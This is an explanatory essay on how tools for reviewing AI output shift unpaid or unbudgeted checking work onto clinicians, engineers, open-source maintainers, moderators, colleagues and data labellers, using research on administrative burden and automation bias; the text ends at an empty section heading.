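# How tools for reviewing AI shift unpaid work onto human reviewers

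## What do people do when they review an AI's work?

Human review of AI means having a person approve, check, correct or rate what an AI system does or proposes to do. Companies and lawmakers treat it as a safeguard in which a person notices the system's mistakes and stops them from going further. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider activity, human oversight, as the deliberate work of monitoring a system and intervening when needed. This work takes time, both from people hired to review and from people who wanted the AI to do a chore for them, such as a doctor who wanted her notes typed or a programmer who wanted a bug fixed. Scholars of public administration call the experience of such demands administrative burden, and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

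### Four forms of review

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk in which the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed many kinds of human involvement: approving an output, monitoring with the power to step in, correcting wrong results, pressing a stop button, and examining a decision after someone contests it. For the reviewer, most of these fall into four forms, which differ in what the reviewer sees and can still change.

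People who use an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in steps by operating other software, review its work by approving actions before they run. Before a step with consequences, the agent stops and the screen shows an approval prompt, a request to allow the next action. The reviewer is usually whoever set the task. Suppose someone has an agent tidy an overfull mailbox, and a prompt appears for deleting 340 old messages. The person sees the proposed action and perhaps a line of explanation, and can allow or refuse it. The prompt doesn't show the messages, so the person has to open them separately to see them.

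Checking a finished output comes later, before anyone has relied on it. In many clinics, software now listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. The clinician compares the draft with what she remembers, and can edit it, sign it or throw it away. *For the record*, a review of research on such software, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Clinicians in a simulation took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. In a separate comparison, software produced a first draft for a 15-minute consultation in about a minute. Omissions are the hardest errors to find, since the clinician has to notice something that is not on the page. Clinicians also review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers hospital pilots in which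 clinicians seldom used the drafts, and edited nearly all of those they did use. Many felt that the drafts lightened their load, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

An agent also shows a trace, a record of its plan, steps and reasons, which the user or an employee responsible for the system can follow as it works. The reviewer can stop the agent, redirect it or take over. Someone who has an agent book a weekend away might watch it compare trains, choose a hotel and fill in a form, then stop it on noticing that the form has the wrong Saturday. But the agent does not wait for the reviewer as it would at an approval prompt, so a reviewer who looks away for a minute has in effect consented to whatever happened in that minute. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems, and that real-time oversight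 may be infeasible where many AI components interact.

The last form is rating or correcting outputs. The reviewers are often contractors who label data, but they also include ordinary users, such as a cook who presses the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's recipe. They see an answer, a pair of answers or a suggested label, and can change the score or the label. Their feedback may shape a later version of the system, but it doesn't improve the recipe the cook already has. Some volunteers do much more than rate outputs. At the same seminar, Motahhare Eslami described users who investigate and document the failures of algorithms on their own initiative and find harms that formal audits miss.

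In high-stakes settings, reviewers are chosen more deliberately. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically goes either to subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people trained in how AI systems fail. One person can hold several roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool is also the first to catch its errors, and a programmer may approve an agent's commands, skim its trace and then read the finished code for one small change.

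### Why there is more to review

Software engineering shows the growth of review most clearly. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its stock market listing. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review its work instead of writing code line by line. According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merged into its products rose from single digits in February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, to above 80% by May 2026. Claude also does 26% of the work of developing new Anthropic models, up from none in February 2026, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026).

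The volume matters more for reviewers than the share. On an average day in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day in 2024 reading one colleague's daily output would need more than 22 hours to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Engineers must therefore be reading faster, reading less of the code, or leaving part of the reading to machines. Claude also reviews code, so machines are certainly doing some of the reading, but it is unclear to what extent engineers also read faster or read less. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, or state how much of the generated code goes into use without human changes.

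People are still part of the process even as models improve. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes an amended filing in which Anthropic said it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If the company keeps to that position, its engineers will have to understand an amount of work that grows much faster than their working hours.

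### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

A person in front of a screen does not by that fact make a system safer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what someone must have in order to reduce it. They name four conditions, and argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four hold:

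- Causal power: the reviewer can change what happens. For a factory robot this may require a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the assessment. Merely watching does not qualify, and neither do what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's objections.
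- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.
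- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A lazy or malicious reviewer fails here, but so may a conscientious one with conflicting duties, such as a hiring manager who has to pick the strongest candidates and also police the fairness of the software that ranks them.

These conditions come from conceptual argument, not an experiment, and they are deliberately vague because how much knowledge is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and are not responsible if they lack any of the three. On their account, a reviewer who signs off on something she had no means of understanding is not morally responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues similarly worry that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the ability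 to do so.

The four forms of review tend to fall short in different ways. A reviewer answering an approval prompt has complete power over one action but often knows very little about it. A contractor who rates answers may understand each of them perfectly but cannot change what the user has already read. A clinician checking a draft note has the power and the knowledge but too little time. The work of reviewing can also make review less effective. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure and exhaustion among the things that undermine oversight. They also include, in some cases, the duty to file a report after overriding the system, because a reviewer who doubts that she can justify an override may let a bad output stand.

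### Automation bias

A reviewer can have the power, the knowledge and the will to catch an error and still let it through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission). People may also make the opposite mistake and stop using a good system altogether after many false alarms.

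*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, examines an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group scored correctly.

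| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experimenters simulated the AI, and the radiologists were not treating real patients, so the percentages may not be the same in a hospital. But the comparison is between readings by the same radiologists, so it is hard to explain the drop by anything except the suggestion.

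It is less clear whether experience protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it marked an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases. Nine readers are too few to overturn the mammogram result, in which even the most experienced group lost more than a third of its accuracy.

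Reviewers who spot the right answer don't always act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another study of breast imaging, tested doctors in training in a simulation. In 19.4% of the cases where they had scored the image correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort and when they held a more favourable view of AI. The effort result matters most for the design of review tools, because the tool's builder decides how many clicks a correction takes.

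An error that a reviewer accepts can lead to more errors later. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI links a small change in a program's appearance to an unrelated problem report, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. Later stages then summarise the change wrongly and send it to a colleague with the wrong expertise.

### Measuring accuracy and speed

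Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the reviewer gathers signs of trouble until there seem to be enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who steps in on slight evidence will catch more faults, but also reject more good work, than one who waits for strong evidence. Describing a reviewer's accuracy therefore takes two numbers, the miss rate (the share of faulty items the reviewer lets through) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound items the reviewer rejects or flags). Throughput, the number of items reviewed in a given time, describes speed.

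Suppose a reviewer spends five hours on 200 outputs, of which 10 are faulty.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| All outputs | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The miss rate is 40% (4 out of 10), and the false alarm rate is 10% (19 out of 190). Throughput is 40 items an hour, or 90 seconds per item.

The share of correct decisions would be misleading as the only score here. This reviewer judged 177 of the 200 outputs correctly, or 88.5%. Because faults are rare, someone who approved everything unread would have been right about 190, or 95%, and finished much faster, but would have missed every fault. Rare faults also make real checking laborious. The reviewer worked for 50 minutes per fault found, and 19 of the 25 flags were mistaken, so somebody has to look at those outputs again.

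Both error rates measure reviewers' mistakes about the AI's output. If a radiologist accepts an AI's false marking of an aneurysm, she raises a false alarm about the patient, but the error counts here as a miss because she failed to catch a faulty output.

Throughput is by far the easiest of these numbers to obtain, because the software can log every decision and how long it took. Measuring miss rates requires knowing which outputs were faulty. Dratsch and colleagues knew because they had planted the errors themselves. An employer has to do the same, or pay a second person to check a sample of the outputs the first reviewer approved.

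## What does research on administrative burden say, and does it apply to reviewers?

Most research on administrative burden concerns people who deal with the state, such as applicants for food aid, parents renewing a child's health insurance and voters trying to register. Its standard framework comes from *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014), which examines how a procedure burdens the person who has to get through it. Reviewers of AI also have to get through procedures that somebody else designed, but their position differs from an applicant's in ways that limit how far the findings apply to them.

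### Three costs, and how they differ from red tape

Moynihan and colleagues define administrative burden as a person's experience of policy implementation as onerous, so the burden is distinct from the rule behind it. For example, someone who reads English poorly may be unable to complete a form that takes an accountant ten minutes.

Most applicants face learning costs first. To claim from SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food, a person has to find out that it exists, whether she qualifies, how much it pays and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews, fees and journeys that follow. Psychological costs include the stigma of claiming, the loss of autonomy under an official's scrutiny and the stress of not knowing whether the claim will succeed. Fewer people complete their applications, for example, when officials take their fingerprints.

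These costs are hard to separate in practice. Letting people apply by post spares them both the trip to a welfare office and the embarrassment of sitting in one. If more people then apply, either may be the reason.

Moynihan and colleagues distinguish administrative burden from red tape. Researchers on red tape have mainly studied employees, have looked only at the effort of complying, and usually exclude any rule that serves a legitimate purpose. Administrative burden also covers learning and psychological costs, and a procedure can be burdensome but still worth having. An income check, for instance, stops public money from going to people who don't qualify. Administrative burden is therefore the better fit for the review of AI, even though many reviewers are employees. Checking an AI-drafted medical record can become tiresome, but it is not red tape on the usual definition because it has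 an obvious purpose.

Some economists argue that hassle can be useful, because only people who really need a benefit will put up with it. Behavioural economists generally expect hassle to drive away those most in need. Kleinman (2026) considers the dispute unresolved in the empirical literature.

### Why a small burden can have a large effect

In the early 2000s Wisconsin added one form to the application for BadgerCare, its public health insurance for low-income working families. Applicants had to take the form to their employer, who would confirm that the job came with no affordable insurance. State officials expected enrolment to fall by 2 to 3%. Within a year it had fallen by 20% among children and 17.6% among parents. Some families did not know about the new requirement, and others were embarrassed to show the form to an employer. Employers also had little reason to fill it in. Officials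 concluded that the form did little to keep ineligible families out, because few applicants could get affordable insurance at work. The state went back to doing the check itself.

Moynihan and colleagues explain such results with behavioural economics. People put off a nuisance even when the delay will do them much more harm later, and they tend to stay in their current situation. They may also misjudge the stakes. For example, someone who doesn't expect to fall ill sees little point in an insurance form. According to social psychology, people also dislike being told what to do, and they care about the fairness of a procedure at least as much as its result. An administrator who looks only at the length of a form will miss these effects.

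Researchers usually measure the harm from administrative burden by take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Take-up is close to 100% for Social Security and Medicare, the nearly universal American programmes for pensions and older people's health care, but lower for programmes that test applicants' income. The blog Healthcare Economist (2025) lists the take-up figures from *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025), which returned to the subject a decade after the original framework.

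| Programme | Moynihan and colleagues | Herd and Moynihan |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP (food aid) | about 67% | 82% |
| Medicaid (health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities) | 50–70% | 50% of adults, 65% of children |
| Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (cash aid) | 42–52% | 28% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit (a tax credit for low-paid workers) | 75% | 77% |

The two columns draw on different estimates, so they are only a rough guide to change over time. Paperwork also isn't the only reason people go without benefits. In a survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps (now called SNAP) but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply. Many did not want to depend on what they saw as government handouts. The framework counts that reluctance as a psychological cost, but a shorter form would not remove it.

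Experiments show the effects of burdens more clearly, and the best known concern the Earned Income Tax Credit. Surveys had found that 43% of eligible people had never heard of the credit, and that 33% wrongly believed they did not qualify. The tax authority sends reminders to people who appear eligible but haven't claimed. In a 2011 working paper that Moynihan and colleagues discuss, Bhargava and Manoli found that these reminders produced a 41% jump in take-up among this group. In their field experiment, a second reminder brought in more claims, and simple notices that mentioned the size of the benefit worked better than complex notices or ones that left it out. Mailings meant to reduce stigma, by telling people that many of their peers claimed or that the credit rewarded hard work, did not raise take-up.

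Moynihan and colleagues find the strongest evidence for compliance costs and accept that the evidence on psychological costs is weaker, at least for take-up. In one experiment, people who received help with the SNAP application were almost 80% more likely to apply than people who were only told they qualified. Later work supports this finding. Kleinman (2024), in *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs*, found that a scheme making it easier for elderly people on another income-tested benefit to join SNAP raised take-up by 3.75 percentage points, or about 18%. The scheme worked best where the state enrolled people automatically.

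Automatic renewal matters as much as automatic enrolment. During the pandemic, people on Medicaid kept their coverage without renewing it. After that policy expired in 2023, nearly a third of recipients lost their coverage, mostly for procedural reasons such as missing paperwork, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025). An evaluation led by Herd and Moynihan found that automating renewals helped eligible people stay in the programme.

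Fannin (2025), in *Can reducing administrative burdens increase benefit amounts?*, used SNAP's quality control data to show that simplified reporting reduced payment error rates and increased benefits. Under this option, states require recipients to report less between certifications, the dates on which a household must prove again that it qualifies. Part of the fall in errors may reflect a narrower definition of error, since a household that no longer has to report a small change in income cannot make an error by leaving it out. Households were also reporting facts about themselves, whereas reviewers look for mistakes in an AI's work. The result makes it plausible that a lighter review procedure could also be more accurate, but only tests on reviewers can establish that.

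### Who decides where the burden falls

Moynihan and colleagues argue that political choices often determine who bears administrative burden. They use Social Security as their model of how an institution can shift that burden from individuals to itself. The programme has strict rules and needs a lifetime of earnings records to calculate a pension, but applicants supply almost none of this information because the state collects the records year by year. Its error rate is close to zero.

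They also argue that burdens are opaque, which makes them attractive to politicians. Voters and legislators debate who should qualify for a programme and how generous it should be, but hardly anyone debates the number of questions on the form. An official can therefore restrict a programme by lengthening the form and call the change a technical fix or a precaution against fraud.

Their evidence is a case study of Medicaid in Wisconsin under three governors, based on 24 interviews and a large collection of official documents. Tommy Thompson, who wanted health insurance to make low-paid work more attractive than welfare, created BadgerCare in 1999. His administration shortened the forms and put enrolment staff in clinics and schools, partly because the federal government insisted on simpler applications. Enrolment in the state's programme grew from about 215,000 to 510,000 by 2008. Scott Walker,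 governor from 2011, thought the programme had grown too large and tried to bring back documentation requirements in the name of preventing fraud, though the evidence of fraud by applicants was largely anecdotal. A commission he set up predicted that its recommendations would save $455 million a year, but it did not consider how many eligible people would drop out. The federal government blocked most of the changes.

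Other writers attribute less of the burden to deliberate design. Kyle, in *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access*, draws on time spent in the White House budget office. Besides deliberate obstruction, Kyle describes "benign neglect", in which small early decisions have large effects that nobody foresaw, and layering, in which each addition is meant to help. The food stamp law of 1964, for example, was fairly simple. Later laws let households deduct various expenses from their income, which brought in people with unusual needs, such as older Americans with high medical bills. But each deduction added a question to the form and another document to find. Moynihan (2023), in *Understanding Elections from an Administrative Burden Perspective*, also names neglect as a cause, along with governments' lack of capacity to make their procedures easier.

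Tennessee is an extreme example of this accumulation. Conversable Economist (2025), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Herd and Moynihan's article, reports from the article that the state's Medicaid renewal packet was 47 pages long. Almost 250,000 children lost coverage between 2016 and 2019, and unreturned forms accounted for 67% of the losses. Many families probably never received the packet because the state had an old address for them.

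The Wisconsin study contains evidence for both views. Walker's proposals fit the theory of deliberate choice well, but the employer form fits it only partly. Officials under Jim Doyle, who governed between Thompson and Walker, introduced the form to stop people from giving up insurance at work for a public plan, but they didn't know it would drive away a fifth of the children. Whoever designs a procedure therefore decides who will do the work, even without knowing how much work it is, and that is probably the safer lesson for AI. A company that adds an approval prompt after every embarrassing incident could end up with a process as burdensome as the 47-page packet without anyone having wanted it.

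Reducing one group's burden does not always increase another's. Moynihan gives three examples from elections. Early voting makes voting easier for voters but creates more work for election officials. New rules on postal voting in Texas made things harder for both groups. Automatic voter registration in Washington, DC, reduced the work for both, because the city already held most of the information it needed.

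Automation can also fail to reduce burdens as intended. Healthcare Economist describes how Indiana hired IBM to modernise its benefits system. Applying remotely lowered people's compliance costs, but the new system was inflexible and full of errors. Clients struggled with it, and enrolment in SNAP, Medicaid and cash aid dropped sharply, most of all in poorer counties.

### People who carry out procedures

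Researchers applied the term "administrative burden" in this sense to election officials before they applied it to benefit claimants. Moynihan and colleagues took their definition from a 2012 study of local election officials, which Moynihan had written with Barry Burden and others. Election officials carry out procedures on behalf of the public, so they resemble reviewers more closely than claimants do.

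Officials who found a policy burdensome were more likely to want someone else to take over responsibility for it. They also saw more flaws and less merit in the policy, sometimes in ways that were demonstrably wrong, and were more opposed to related innovations. The study found associations, so disliking a policy may also make its procedures feel more burdensome. Either way, the findings are a reason for caution when asking reviewers whether a check is worthwhile. A clinician who says she never finds problems in AI-drafted notes may be right, or she may be fed up with reading them, so her opinion is better evidence of the burden than of the drafts' quality.

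Little research has used the framework to study people who have to decide whether to trust an AI's output. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, set up a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o model that used an official policy manual to answer questions about SNAP. They interviewed ten people who had been turned down for SNAP at least once. Each participant read a simulated rejection letter, questioned the chatbot and imagined a situation in which they would use it.

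Participants thought the chatbot would reduce several of the usual burdens. Its explanation was clearer than the letter itself, and they could ask as many questions as they liked without feeling like a nuisance. But it also brought new work. Some worried about where their personal information would go and would have wanted to find out about the system's security before using it. Others were unsure whether its answers were correct and would have checked them, which Jo and colleagues count as a compliance cost. One participant liked the chatbot because it would save an hour on hold to the benefits office, but would then have looked for the official website and phoned the office "just to double-check".

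Five of the ten participants accepted the answers without checking them, although the researchers had built warnings about possible errors into the system and stressed them in the interviews. The study was small and exploratory. Its participants came from a single online forum, nine of them had a university or professional degree, and they were describing what they would do in an imagined case. Nobody had hired them to review anything. The study shows that the three costs can describe the work of checking an AI, and that a warning label leaves this work to users without ensuring that they do it.

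### Where the comparison breaks down

The costs apply fairly well to reviewers. Someone whose agent asks permission to delete 340 old messages has to work out what the request covers (a learning cost), look through the messages (a compliance cost) and put up with the interruption (a psychological cost). Stigma is the main exception, because being asked to check a machine's work isn't shameful.

The incentives carry over much less well, because burden leads claimants to give up on a benefit but gives reviewers a reason to approve. A claimant puts up with a form to get food or insurance. A clinician gets no such benefit from finding an error in a drafted note, and she saves several minutes by not looking for one. Even the owner of the mailbox, who does want something from the agent, will get it sooner by clicking "allow".

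Many reviewers also work under a contract, so they are paid for some of the effort and their employer can require it. A claimant can abandon a claim when the process becomes too burdensome, but an employee usually has to keep opening the items and recording a decision on each. Her employer can't easily make her read them, though.

A reviewer often checks on behalf of somebody else. Herd and Moynihan begin their 2025 article with Abel Sewell, a five-year-old boy in Tennessee who had survived leukaemia and needed monthly blood tests when his Medicaid coverage lapsed. His mother spent months trying to restore it, and eventually took out a second mortgage to pay the bills. She persisted because her own child stood to lose. If a reviewer gives up checking a drafted medical record, the patient bears most of the risk, and may not know that there was anything to review.

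For the same reason, the argument that hassle usefully screens out the less needy does not apply to reviewers. When a reviewer tires of checking, there is no reason to think the outputs left unread are the ones that least needed checking.

The most troublesome difference is what the institution can see. In *Why leave benefits on the table?*, Gray (2018) examined SNAP records from several states and found that more than half of the households that joined left within a year, with departures concentrated in the months when recipients had to submit substantial paperwork. That timing was reason to suspect the paperwork, even without asking the families why they left. Wisconsin likewise learned the effect of its employer form from a fall in enrolment.

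Departures are an imperfect signal even for claimants. An official who wants a smaller programme can assume that everyone who leaves was ineligible. That would have been badly wrong in Tennessee, where the state found as few as 5% of the people it dropped from Medicaid to be ineligible, according to KFF Health News. But someone can at least count the people who are missing from the rolls.

A reviewer who gives up can still leave a complete set of records. The reviewer in the earlier example spends five hours on 200 outputs, 10 of them faulty, and catches 6 of the faults. If she now reads only the first 100 as carefully as before, she spends two and a half hours on them, and approving the other 100 unchecked at six seconds each takes ten minutes. If the faults are spread evenly, she catches 3 of the 5 in the first half and none of the 5 in the second, so her miss rate rises from 40% to 70%.

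The log still contains 200 decisions, but the reviewer now gets through 75 items an hour instead of 40 and flags about half as many outputs as before. A manager could notice both changes and ask about them. But reviewers would also work faster and flag less if the AI had improved, and a manager who has just paid for a new version may well prefer that explanation.

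## When is checking an AI unpaid work, and who gains from it?

The reviewer who spent five hours on 200 outputs could have been a volunteer, a salaried employee or a contractor earning a few cents per item. People might call her checking "unpaid work" in all three cases, but they would mean something different each time, and different people would save money.

### Three meanings of "unpaid"

Sometimes nobody pays for the time spent checking an AI's work. When a volunteer who maintains a free piece of software reviews a change that a stranger generated with AI, the stranger saves the time it would have taken to check it. When a traveller looks up whether a chatbot was right about a visa, the company behind the chatbot saves the cost of making its answers more reliable.

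Unbudgeted review happens in paid hours, but nobody has set aside time for it. Suppose a colleague sends an employee an AI-written market report, and she has to find out which of its figures are real before a meeting. Her salary stays the same, but the checking displaces other work or runs into her evening. The colleague saves time. The employer gains if she stays late without overtime pay, but loses if she drops more valuable work to do the check.

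Piece-rate workers earn money for some parts of a job and nothing for others. A platform may pay a data labeller for each label that the client accepts, but not for reading instructions, taking a qualifying test or redoing rejected work. Suppose she earns 5 cents a label and completes 120 labels an hour, which makes $6. If every hour of labelling brings another 20 minutes of unpaid work, she earns $4.50 for each hour she works. The client gets the same data as if it had paid for the extra 20 minutes.

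A higher rate per label would compensate the labeller. The employee with the market report mainly needs more time, or fewer reports.

### Users who check the answers they get

Checking seems to be routine among people who use AI a lot. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 users in Kenya and Nigeria, most of whom used AI every day, and found that 84.6% cross-checked its outputs against other sources. Google was the most common (64.5%), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24.1%) and Wikipedia (13.9%). They use "alignment debt" to mean the extra effort people make when a system poorly fits their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information.

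Of the users who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of other users. Some of the checking is therefore probably a response to faults in the product, but much of it may be ordinary caution, since most users without such complaints also checked.

Oyemike and colleagues recruited people through social media and through university, professional and technology networks. About 95% were under 35 and most had higher education, so the figure may not hold for other users. The researchers asked whether people checked and which sources they used, but not how long checking took. Most people consulted only one source, which suggests a typical check is short.

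Even a short check costs people more where mobile data is expensive, because every extra search uses data. Users who complained of slow loading or weak signal checked somewhat less often than other users (80.7% against 87.2%), though the difference could be due to chance.

The AI company learns little from most of these checks. If someone catches a chatbot's mistake by searching Google and then moves on, the company doesn't find out. It gains data only if she corrects the chatbot or rates its answer, and only if the company keeps that feedback.

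### Volunteers who read what others generate

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and modify. Outsiders propose changes to a project through pull requests, which its maintainers, many of them volunteers, read and merge into the software or reject. Writing a plausible change used to take effort and some knowledge of the project, which limited the number of pull requests. With AI, a person can produce a plausible change in minutes without understanding it.

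*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-generated pull requests to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. The study examined 294 widely used projects and estimated how each would have developed from 2025 onwards if earlier patterns had continued. The number of pull requests rose and the share that maintainers merged fell. Among people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the estimate. The method can't isolate the effect of AI, because anything else that changed in 2025 would also affect the comparison.

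The extra reviewing work at cURL, a program for transferring data, is easier to attribute to AI. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. As AI-generated reports came in, reviewers went from reading about six reports for each valid one to reading 20 or 30, and the project ended the payments in January 2026.

Reviewing also used to give maintainers something in return. A beginner's mistakes showed what the beginner had misunderstood, so a reviewer could help, and some beginners later became maintainers. One mentor told a mailing list that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots to validate their code". The people who submit the code can still benefit. Maintainers suspect that some are padding their profiles on GitHub, the main site for hosting such projects, to impress employers.

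AI slop pull requests are very unevenly spread across projects, however. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop" or similar. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, in only 76 projects. Two projects accounted for over 40% of them, and half of the affected projects had fewer than five. A typical slop pull request added 33 lines of code, received one comment and was closed within three days, often without explanation from the maintainer.

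These numbers are a minimum, because the search misses bad pull requests that maintainers reject without labelling. They grew quickly, from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, but they still make it hard to believe that AI submissions are overwhelming most popular projects. A small number of projects seem to do much of the extra work, and averages across thousands of projects hide this.

Maintainers benefit from AI as well. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports a survey in which six of ten maintainers used AI tools in their own work. Three of the nine who answered an open question mentioned the burden of review. The sample is tiny, but the comments describe work that is easy to overlook. Maintainers spent time finding out how a contributor had used AI even when the contribution was otherwise acceptable.

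Scientific publishing has a similar problem at arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review and volunteer moderators screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. According to The Decoder, arXiv had already started requiring proof of acceptance for computer science review articles, partly to relieve its moderators. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every author to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap.

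Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the cap on each author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and October might have been even busier without it. But the cap cannot stop more authors from submitting. AI also makes parts of research faster, so some of the moderators' extra hours go to sound papers that would otherwise have appeared later or not at all. The authors get credit for those papers, while the moderators do the extra screening unpaid.

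### Colleagues who receive AI-assisted work

Employees describe the same transfer of effort inside companies. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,534 people at Microsoft, which included an open question about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. In their answers, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work downstream, so that they had to verify claims the sender had not verified, cut through unnecessary length, or redo the work.

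One employee found it disrespectful when a document took more effort to understand than the sender had put into creating it. Another objected to colleagues who answer a question by pasting it into a chatbot, and asked them to "assume I've already asked the AI". Fourteen people complained about labels with requests for the recipient to verify AI-generated content, and one of them compared this to subcontracting.

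The 18.9% is a share of the roughly 990 answers to the open question, not of all 1,534 participants. Because the question was about good and bad practice, someone who often receives unchecked work may have written about something else, and someone who mentioned the problem may have met it only once. The survey is good evidence that employees recognise the problem, but Choudhuri and colleagues did not measure how many hours employees lose to it.

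Most respondents (630, or 63.6%) thought the sender should at least read and verify the work before passing it on. Employers don't always make that easy. One respondent admitted to dumping work into AI like everyone else, "because they tell me to". *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes the same pressure in software companies, where managers require AI use and reward volume. Pull requests multiply while the number of reviewers stays the same. A programmer whose manager counts pull requests gets credit for each one, while a colleague who spends an hour reviewing one may get none.

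In astronomy, somebody has to catch every invented citation and subtly wrong line of code that AI produces. In *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026) expect this work to follow existing inequalities. They warn that it may fall disproportionately on junior researchers and women, who already do most of the tasks that don't lead to promotion. The prediction is plausible, but they give no measurements of who does the checking.

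### Data workers paid by the piece

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed people who label or check data through online platforms, including "AI reviewers". On average, respondents spent 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned $58.76 a month from them, or about $1.10 an hour. This figure is rough because it divides one average by another, and it depends on what the workers counted as time on a platform. Their paid hours earned more than $1.10 if they included time spent searching for tasks, and their real rate was lower if they left out unpaid preparation.

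Three-quarters of the workers relied on platform income to pay their bills. A worker in that position can't easily refuse an unpaid qualifying test, because the test may be the only way to get the next paid task.

*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, identifies more unpaid tasks: writing proposals, applying for jobs, learning new skills and managing their own projects. Job descriptions rarely mention these tasks. The study's model of how AI affects an occupation scores each task from 0 to 1 by how directly it produces income, with unpaid tasks near 0. The study also cites 2023 research that found workers in developing regions do a disproportionate amount of unpaid labour. However, freelancers do many kinds of work besides reviewing AI, and a list of unpaid tasks doesn't show how many hours those tasks take.

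The evidence is therefore better on how little data workers earn than on how much of their time goes unpaid. The client's gain is clearer, since the client receives finished labels it can use to train or test a system and pays only for the tasks the platform counts as work.

### Does AI save more time than checking takes?

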